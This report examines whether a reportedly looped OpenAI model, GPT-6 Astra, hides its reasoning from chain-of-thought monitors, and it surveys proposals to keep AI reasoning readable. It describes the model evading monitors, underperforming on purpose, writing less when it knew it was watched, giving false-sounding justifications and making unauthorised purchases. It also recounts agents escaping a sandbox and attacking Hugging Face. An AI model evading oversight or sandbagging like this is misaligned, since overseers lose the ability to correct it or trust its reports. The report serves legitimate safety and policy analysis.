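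Pachocki did not say whether Astra uses a looped design. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design, which comes close to an admission. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company had not intended this. The dispute therefore seems to be more about how the technique affects the reasoning than about whether Astra uses it.

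Raschka thinks Astra very probably loops, but he points out that an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

### What "within a factor of two" rules out

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the claim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by supposing that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has 180. If GPT-4 did have 120, Pachocki's statement would allow Astra up to 240. Arike estimates that Astra has three or four loops, because he expects a looped model to store somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. For example, 80 layers run three times, or 60 run four times, would give 240.

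Alexander imagines a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of thinking. A 120-layer model would need at least nine forward passes, so its reasoning would have to go through at least eight written tokens. A 240-layer model would need at least five passes and four tokens. Pachocki's number therefore rules out the worst case, in which Astra works through long arguments without writing anything. But doubling the depth could halve the number of intermediate results a monitor sees.

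GPT-4 is also an odd comparison, because it came out in 2023 and OpenAI's later models may be shallower. If Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 80 layers, a 240-layer Astra would be three times as deep, and Pachocki's statement would still be true.

### Whether OpenAI could turn up the loops

Greenblatt welcomed the figure but noted that the depth might be a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would perform better that way. He also asked whether the design would make it natural to increase the depth enormously in a future model. He would be much less concerned if more loops brought little benefit.

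Huginn has such a dial, and it could make good use of 64 loops even though it rarely ran that many in training. Other designs are less flexible. Arike cites work by Fu and colleagues in which a 318-million-parameter model's performance became unpredictable once it ran more loops than it had in training. He took this from a literature summary by Fable, an Anthropic model, and says he has not read most of the papers himself. OpenAI has not said how many loops Astra used in training, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

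The argument about future models is mostly about computing power. In the same summary, small models looped up to 12 times improved roughly with the logarithm of their effective depth, which is the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Alexander says a company with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between more loops per token and more tokens, and he infers that OpenAI found the best balance at about two to four loops. He also doesn't think unlimited looping would work yet, because models have no examples of long reasoning in vectors to learn from.

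These are reasons to expect few loops for now, but a better training method could change the balance.

### The case that looping hides nothing new

Raschka, in a short post soon after the report, called looping "a tiny architectural tweak". A repeated layer adds unseen computation before the next token, but so does an ordinary layer, and neither stops the model from writing out its reasoning. Arike cites a similar argument from a commentator called thebes, who sees no inherent reason why a 32-layer model that loops twice would be harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that doesn't loop. Arike guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights limits what it can compute.

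Raschka also argues that shorter chains of thought are a normal sign of progress, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. He doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret just because it uses fewer tokens.

This is a good argument against attributing every reduction in written reasoning to loops. It is less reassuring about safety, because a monitor has less to read whether the cause is loops, size or better training. Raschka thinks the only valid concern would be that looped models present fake reasoning more often than ordinary ones, but a monitor also can't read reasoning that never appears in the text.

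There is little direct evidence on whether recurrence shortens written reasoning. Raschka describes an August 2026 paper, *Full-bandwidth transformer*, whose 1-billion-parameter model combines the last hidden state from one position with the next token's embedding. The model wrote shorter solutions to competition maths problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions. Like Coconut, it also passes vectors from one token to the next, which Astra reportedly does not do.

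Arike accepts that a looped model and an ordinary model of equal depth are equally worrying, but he worries more about looped models in general because they make great depth easier to reach. A developer who wants a much deeper ordinary model has to run the extra layers throughout training and can't add more afterwards. With a looped model, the developer can use less compute by training with a few loops, then try running more. Arike therefore thinks someone is much more likely to build a looped model with a depth of 10,000 operations than an ordinary model that deep.

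### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

Greenblatt had also asked whether Astra's ability to reason unseen was a jump above the trend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, gives a partial answer. It reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with OpenAI's earlier models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
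| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow an instruction about their own wording | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor catches from the chain of thought, when the model is trying to avoid detection | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The maths result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve problems that take a person about 8.6 times as long as those Sol could solve. AISI warns that this figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

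The row about wording measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. In one example, OpenAI gave three models a physics question and asked them to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction for much of its chain of thought, then broke it, and Sol never managed to follow it. Astra wrote its whole calculation in alternating letters and got the answer right. OpenAI considers this ability a warning sign because a model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

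Six months earlier, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions to control its reasoning in just 0.3% of chains that were 10,000 characters long. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's because longer chains are harder to control, but at equal lengths Astra still controlled its reasoning far better than Sol and GPT-5.5.

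OpenAI also tested how much a monitor could learn when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. It used a set of tests from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which a second model reads the record of a task and answers a question about what the first model did. For example, it might have to say whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears:

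$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and correctly clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything as cheating scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out evidence the monitors needed. Some were empty or nearly so. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in two of the tests, where Astra gave independent-sounding reasons for answers that something else had influenced. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did.

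### How far Astra could evade monitors

In other tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and avoid detection. Astra was much better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. In one test, learning that a monitor would read its reasoning led Astra to write less, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything.

Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage in OpenAI's tests, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert level in the company's production system. Seeing the actions helps much less when a model underperforms on purpose, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

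Astra failed to hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a difficult maths problem while doing a programming job. The problems normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Whenever Astra solved one, a monitor that saw the full record detected it. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires little written reasoning. The result fits Pachocki's claim about depth, since a model only moderately deeper than GPT-4 should still have to write down long calculations. But the set of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning has grown considerably.

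OpenAI released Astra anyway because it behaved better than Sol in most alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. But OpenAI identified these cases by judging the chain of thought, so the difference could be partly due to Astra's reasoning revealing less. Tests that scored actions directly provide better evidence. In simulated workplaces, for instance, unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra when neither model had been told when to ask for permission.

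Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about its alignment. AISI had too little time to test whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

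### Whether the architecture was responsible

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference in controllability. It had noticed that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas researchers had found that this training reduced controllability in earlier models. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover the jump in unwritten reasoning, where extra depth should matter most. OpenAI also found that the two changes were correlated.

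Pachocki gave his promised explanation on 6 September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
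- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter without any written reasoning.

None of these reasons requires a looped model. The argument about pretraining also has some experimental support. On 10 November, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models did more without written reasoning when their base models, the versions that have only learned to predict text, had lower perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is:

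$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if eight tokens were equally likely. One plausible reason for the link is that predicting text often requires solving a problem, such as adding 36 and 59, in a single forward pass.

But the researchers also found that "some architectural changes" improve unwritten reasoning. The summary of their study doesn't mention looping, but the finding weakens the case that architecture made no difference to Astra. Pachocki's original claim was narrower: monitorability would be declining even without architectural changes. That can be true even if such changes also speed up the decline.

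A rough calculation shows why it is so hard to divide the blame. Astra's improvement of 8.6 times amounts to about 3.1 doublings. By the estimate in *Think Fast*, in which each doubling takes 1.3 times as many layers, it would take

$$1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$$

times as many layers. If Sol is much shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be that much deeper than Sol without contradicting Pachocki. But that estimate is shaky, especially for repeated layers, and OpenAI hasn't published either model's depth. Better pretraining could account for some of the jump, or most of it. The clearest test would be to train two versions of the same model on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare what each can do without writing.

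In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argued that better prediction is the main reason chains of thought become harder to monitor, and that designs such as looping add to the problem. Three months after the original report, the post still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped.

The OpenAI team measured unwritten ability and controllability, which are only indirect signs of whether a monitor will fail. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes a commercial pressure unrelated to loops. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but the long chain takes more computing power and time.

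### Since the launch

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. In September, Korbak and Balesni had backed Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth, and all three had worked with him on the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues about preserving readable reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been warning colleagues that models were becoming harder to monitor, and Korbak believes he lost his job for this. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. The three denied a rumour within the company that they had tipped off The Information about Astra. The episode shows that people who thought the first reports exaggerated could still be worried about where OpenAI was heading, but it is not evidence about Astra's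 design.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check the work of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't say how many records this involved or why the monitor got worse. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have made the violations look harmless, and AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. If the result holds up, keeping the reasoning readable won't be enough, because the monitor must also avoid taking it at face value.

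Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether other companies have followed OpenAI. Forum users speculated in April and May that Anthropic's Mythos was a looped model, partly because its score jumped on a test of searching through networks. Better training could explain the jump equally well. Alexander points out that Anthropic could have built an ordinary 180-layer model and nobody outside would know. The available tests suggest that Astra is unusual, at least for now. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

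According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity figures for their base models and are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI is considering using monitors that read a model's internal vectors and training models to confess what they have done. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

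Only a few developers who publish their designs use loops so far, but the reasons to do so are growing. In September, two months after Nanbeige4.2 and Loopie came out, researchers published *SMELT*, which Raschka describes as a comparison of looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same compute per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for earlier tokens. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice and use shorter vectors to offset the extra computation. From experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, *SMELT* estimates that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. That saving is large enough to interest a company that spends heavily on training, but the design makes a model only one and a half times as deep.

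## Calls to keep reasoning in natural language

If looping saves a company money, the company needs a reason not to use it. Safety researchers began offering reasons soon after Coconut appeared, but they disagree about what developers should give up and who should require them to.

### From a request to a joint paper

Biddulph ended his January 2025 post with three proposals. The simplest was to avoid using continuous thoughts. He asked people at AI companies to argue against methods like Coconut, saying that there was plenty of other research to do and that this kind had ambiguous benefits.

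If that failed, governments could pass laws that favour interpretable reasoning. Biddulph expected that a broad duty to explain a model's decisions would be hard to enforce, because plausible explanations are easy to fake. He thought such laws might be easier to pass early, before laboratories had invested in latent reasoning and so had a reason to oppose them.

As a last resort, researchers could study the vectors with existing interpretability tools. Biddulph was more wary of redesigning Coconut to make it readable, because a slightly more readable version might encourage laboratories to adopt it. Progress in decoding the vectors carries a similar risk, because it weakens the argument for avoiding them.

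Calls to keep reasoning in natural language gained much wider support in July 2025 with the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues warned that models reasoning in continuous vectors might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, citing Coconut and Huginn. They didn't know how much each design would reduce monitorability, and thought a hybrid might keep some of the reasoning visible.

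They recommended that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. They asked for very little on new architectures. A developer "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision if it releases the model. A company could therefore follow the recommendation and still release such a model.

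The authors didn't ask for more because they thought it plausible that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much better aligned, and an unconditional promise to leave the chain of thought alone would rule that out. They wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't bind their employers. That matters for the dispute over Astra because Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the authors, along with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Shlegeris. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Pachocki had helped write the paper asking developers to report such changes.

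The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published similar recommendations in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls for standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, and for developers to report the results in their model cards once such tests exist. The reports would show when monitorability was falling, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to stop it from falling.

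### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's promise to set a limit on further losses of monitorability is the most explicit, but outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed that limit until the company specifies it. Astra's system card also describes attempts to reverse the rise in controllability and to find training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. OpenAI says it is unsure whether these attempts will work.

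In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and his colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the arguments it makes that a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI therefore has its own reason to preserve monitorability. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the safety-case claims they will assess is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

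OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

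A company can damage readable reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research describes technical errors that exposed models' chains of thought to the training signal that judged their behaviour. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. The earlier Opus 4 was also affected, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this kind of training.

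OpenAI has disclosed a similar accident, in which it exposed a model's chain of thought to some of the programs that grade the model's work. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* praised OpenAI for publishing the problem and for changing its report in response to criticism. Both companies made these mistakes without adopting a new architecture, so a promise to avoid reasoning in vectors would not have prevented them.

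Google DeepMind has mostly contributed ways of measuring the problem. Its researchers defined opaque serial depth and devised the scores for legibility and coverage, though Emmons and colleagues say that finding an efficient way to measure monitorability itself is still an open problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) later applied serial depth to DiffusionGemma, a Google Gemma model that refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. It concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future latent reasoning models might not. The researchers hope that developers will keep testing for this, but the paper does not commit Google to doing so.

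### After the report on Astra

The September report led several people to ask for a shared standard. Jasmine Wang wanted several laboratories to commit to avoiding neuralese. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a very large recurrent model, or any other that people couldn't monitor, would be one of the darkest in the history of modern AI. He didn't think Astra was such a model, but said he would love the laboratories to promise never to train one. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organise an industry standard and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

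Mowshowitz collected these appeals in *Astra is hard to monitor* and made an economic case for rules. Readable reasoning helps the company that has it, but much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else, so he expects each company to give up more readability than is good for the public. If deeper models perform better, he doesn't expect companies to keep using shallow ones for long. He calls this a race to the bottom. He would prefer a law, but he thinks it will take too long, so he wants companies to start with explicit public commitments.

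Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also called for legislation, though he thought the public had panicked over a false claim about neuralese. He compared the row to arguing on social media about a listed company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Pachocki has also asked for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

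Calls also came from outside the industry. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) objected to capability gains that make AI harder to scrutinise, arguing that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Galetti, a philosophy researcher, urged the United States and China in a Business Day opinion piece to impose practical limits first and work out the regulation later.

The agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models through internal controls, appoint a team to oversee those controls, hire outside assessors and report to a committee of the board. These commitments are voluntary, and none requires a model's reasoning to stay readable. The signatories will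 meet regularly to set standards, which could include one for readable reasoning.

In November, Pachocki proposed shared limits on how far companies develop their models until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI had linked to unwritten reasoning. The limits would restrict a model's capability, whatever its design, but Pachocki didn't give a number or a starting date. Altman endorsed the idea. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections made Congress more likely to consider new AI legislation, though President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

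### Three ways to write a rule

A rule about readable reasoning could forbid particular architectures, cap serial depth or require a model to pass a test of monitorability. To compare them, take three models:

- an ordinary transformer with 64 layers
- a transformer with 32 layers that runs all of them twice
- a Coconut model with 64 layers that takes six continuous thoughts

Suppose that all of them use vectors of 4,096 numbers and read up to 131,072 tokens. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues then gives 82 steps for each layer:

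$$4 \times 12 + 17 + 17 = 82$$

The ordinary model has a depth of 64 × 82 = 5,248 steps, and so does the looped one if each loop has its own cache. Coconut's six thoughts add six more passes, so its depth is 7 × 5,248 = 36,736. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with a depth above 17,000 that reasons in words, so a cap of 20,000 might be reasonable.

| Rule | 64 layers | 32 layers, looped twice | Coconut |
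|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on looping and continuous thoughts | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Depth cap of 20,000 steps | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Monitorability test | Depends on the result | Probably the same result as the 64-layer model | Fails if it can carry out sabotage and nobody can read its vectors |

The ban is the easiest to understand, and a company can follow it before spending anything on training. But it treats the first two models differently even though both put a vector through 64 layers before each token. Raschka points out that a larger model can also need fewer written steps, which a ban on looping wouldn't prevent. But if the ban didn't cover looping, a developer could go from two loops to two hundred without breaking it.

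A list of forbidden designs also needs constant updating. A ban on feeding back hidden states would not cover Soft Thinking, which feeds back mixtures of tokens. A ban on everything that resembles latent reasoning might also prohibit DiffusionGemma, which seems to have kept most of its transparency. One participant in a forum discussion of such rules suggested banning designs whose serial depth can grow without limit as the model runs, because that property has a precise mathematical definition. This rule would prohibit Coconut but allow the model that loops twice.

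A depth cap goes further and treats ordinary and looped models alike. It would still allow the 32-layer model seven loops and the Coconut model two thoughts. Seven loops make 224 layers in a row, and Irving would call a limit that high a fake bound. So the choice of number matters a great deal, but researchers don't know what depth a dangerous plan would need.

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, partly because training can make a model harder to monitor without changing its depth. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might also pick up skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

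Enforcing a cap requires knowing the architecture, which companies keep secret. A participant in the forum discussion *What is neuralese?* complained that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's claims about Astra's depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators interview employees, who could also report violations to them in confidence, and that the company publish its models' depth as a multiple of an open model's. If the 64-layer model were open, a company could report Coconut's depth as 7 times that model's without revealing how Coconut works. Pachocki also described Astra's depth relative to another model's, but he used GPT-4, whose depth is secret.

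Redwood Research would apply this to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Companies would then have to reveal a deep design before they had built their next product on it.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, proposed a test of monitorability in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Under his rule, laboratories would use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and push it to complete both undetected. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability tools the laboratory uses in practice. If the model failed, the laboratory could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the reasoning harder to read.

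This rule covers hidden reasoning whatever its cause, including accidents in training. It would also allow a Coconut model whose vectors a laboratory could read. But a very weak Coconut model would pass too, because it couldn't carry out the sabotage. The choice of tasks could also determine the result. Astra might have passed a test of sabotage alone, even though OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose.

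Hubinger thinks the hardest question is how much to train the model to evade the monitor before testing it. With too little training, the test may miss what the model could do. He thinks training directly against the monitor will eventually be too harsh, and he would rather match the pressure the model is likely to encounter in normal training.

One person who replied to him expected repeated fights over such details. By the time the results arrived, a company would have an expensive finished model that many employees wanted to release, and it would be tempted to patch the problem with a little extra training instead of starting again. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for, whereas reading chains of thought can reveal other kinds.

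Hubinger answered that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a technique once there is evidence of harm. The other writer doubted that the evidence would come in time, because a new architecture might change how fast unwritten reasoning improves without much changing its current level. Suppose ordinary models double the length of the problems they can solve without writing out their reasoning with each generation, while a new design triples it. If both start at one minute, they reach two and three minutes after one generation, a difference that a noisy test could miss. After four generations they reach 16 and 81 minutes, and by then the company may have built everything around the new design.

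The same writer therefore wanted a limit on architecture as well as a monitorability commitment. For the commitment, they preferred requiring companies to publish the results of many tests over requiring a passing score, since companies have less reason to dispute a test that can't block a release. The limit on architecture would stop a Coconut-like model before anyone trained it, and the published results would show when an ordinary model was becoming harder to monitor.

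### Whether rivals would keep to it

A company that follows such a rule may lose to one that doesn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". Its size relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or whether domestic laws or international agreements are necessary. Since nobody knows the size of the tax yet, they recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance, whichever approach proves necessary.

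*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* guesses that coordination will fail if readable reasoning makes models more than about three times less efficient. The savings so far are much smaller. The upper estimate for *SMELT* is an 18% reduction in training compute, which means an ordinary model needs about 1.2 times as much. A design that reasoned at length in vectors might save far more, but no such design has yet beaten a strong model that reasons in text.

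The same author also warns that if companies hold back for a few years and the agreement then collapses, they might all rush to apply their accumulated computing power to the newly allowed architectures, which could produce a sudden jump in hidden reasoning. But the delay would give researchers a few more years to study AI systems they partly understand and use them for safety research.

Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks companies have a shared interest in agreeing on limits, because nobody wants very capable models that can do serious damage undetected. Mowshowitz adds that even a reckless company would struggle to sell a system it couldn't monitor once the system became unreliable, but he worries that companies might learn this too late.

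Companies also risk breaking competition law if they agree to hold back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the regular meetings under the White House Accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted, but the Accord's legal effect is uncertain.

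### Whether one technique is the right target

Rotatingpaguro objected early on that people worried about AI could perhaps coordinate on something as large as computing power, but not on a small change in technique. Ball's related criticism is that online communities form taboos around words such as "neuralese" and then panic at anything that looks similar. The reaction to Astra partly supports him, since several people softened their criticism after learning that its depth was limited.

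Mowshowitz replied that without reliable information, the best such a community can do is protest loudly at an apparent violation. The protest did get Pachocki to publish a figure within hours. According to Hashim, some critics object to any step that weakens monitoring because they want a norm that companies never sacrifice monitoring for performance. Such a norm is easy to apply, but taken literally it would also forbid making models larger or better at predicting text. Mowshowitz would instead weigh each technique's benefits against its drawbacks, and forbid one outright only if it were too tempting to limit in any other way.

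### Whether chains of thought are worth protecting

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI rejects the goal of keeping reasoning in natural language because he thinks chains of thought were always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. He thinks any strategy that requires them to stay legible will eventually fail. He considers the past effort to protect them worthwhile but doesn't want legibility to become a principle. He also warns that publishing details of new training methods helps other developers catch up, which is an argument against requiring companies to disclose their architectures.

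Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Achiam said he meant that the technique was unsound, not just temporary. Shavit disagreed, because researchers have published many ways to measure how far a monitor can rely on a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* also describes how to improve monitoring by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answers.

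An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed with Achiam and predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal vectors would be better than those that read its text. Greenblatt doubted this and pointed out that the vector monitors could also be better because chains of thought had become useless, which would not be reassuring. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called chains of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability and said that losing them would be a major tragedy. His view carries some weight because interpretability researchers would have to develop the replacement.

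In September 2026 the computer scientist James Mickens objected that security should not depend on reading a model's language. Engineers normally secure a system by limiting what it can do, whatever its goals. The people who want to preserve readable reasoning mostly accept this. Korbak and colleagues say that a clean chain of thought is not by itself strong evidence of safety, and the Frontier Model Forum treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

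But limits on what a system can do also fail, as they did in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt, who helped investigate by reading the agents' chains of thought, said that if the agents had reasoned in vectors, they could have used their faked tool calls to build a much more elaborate false account without leaving signs of it in their reasoning.
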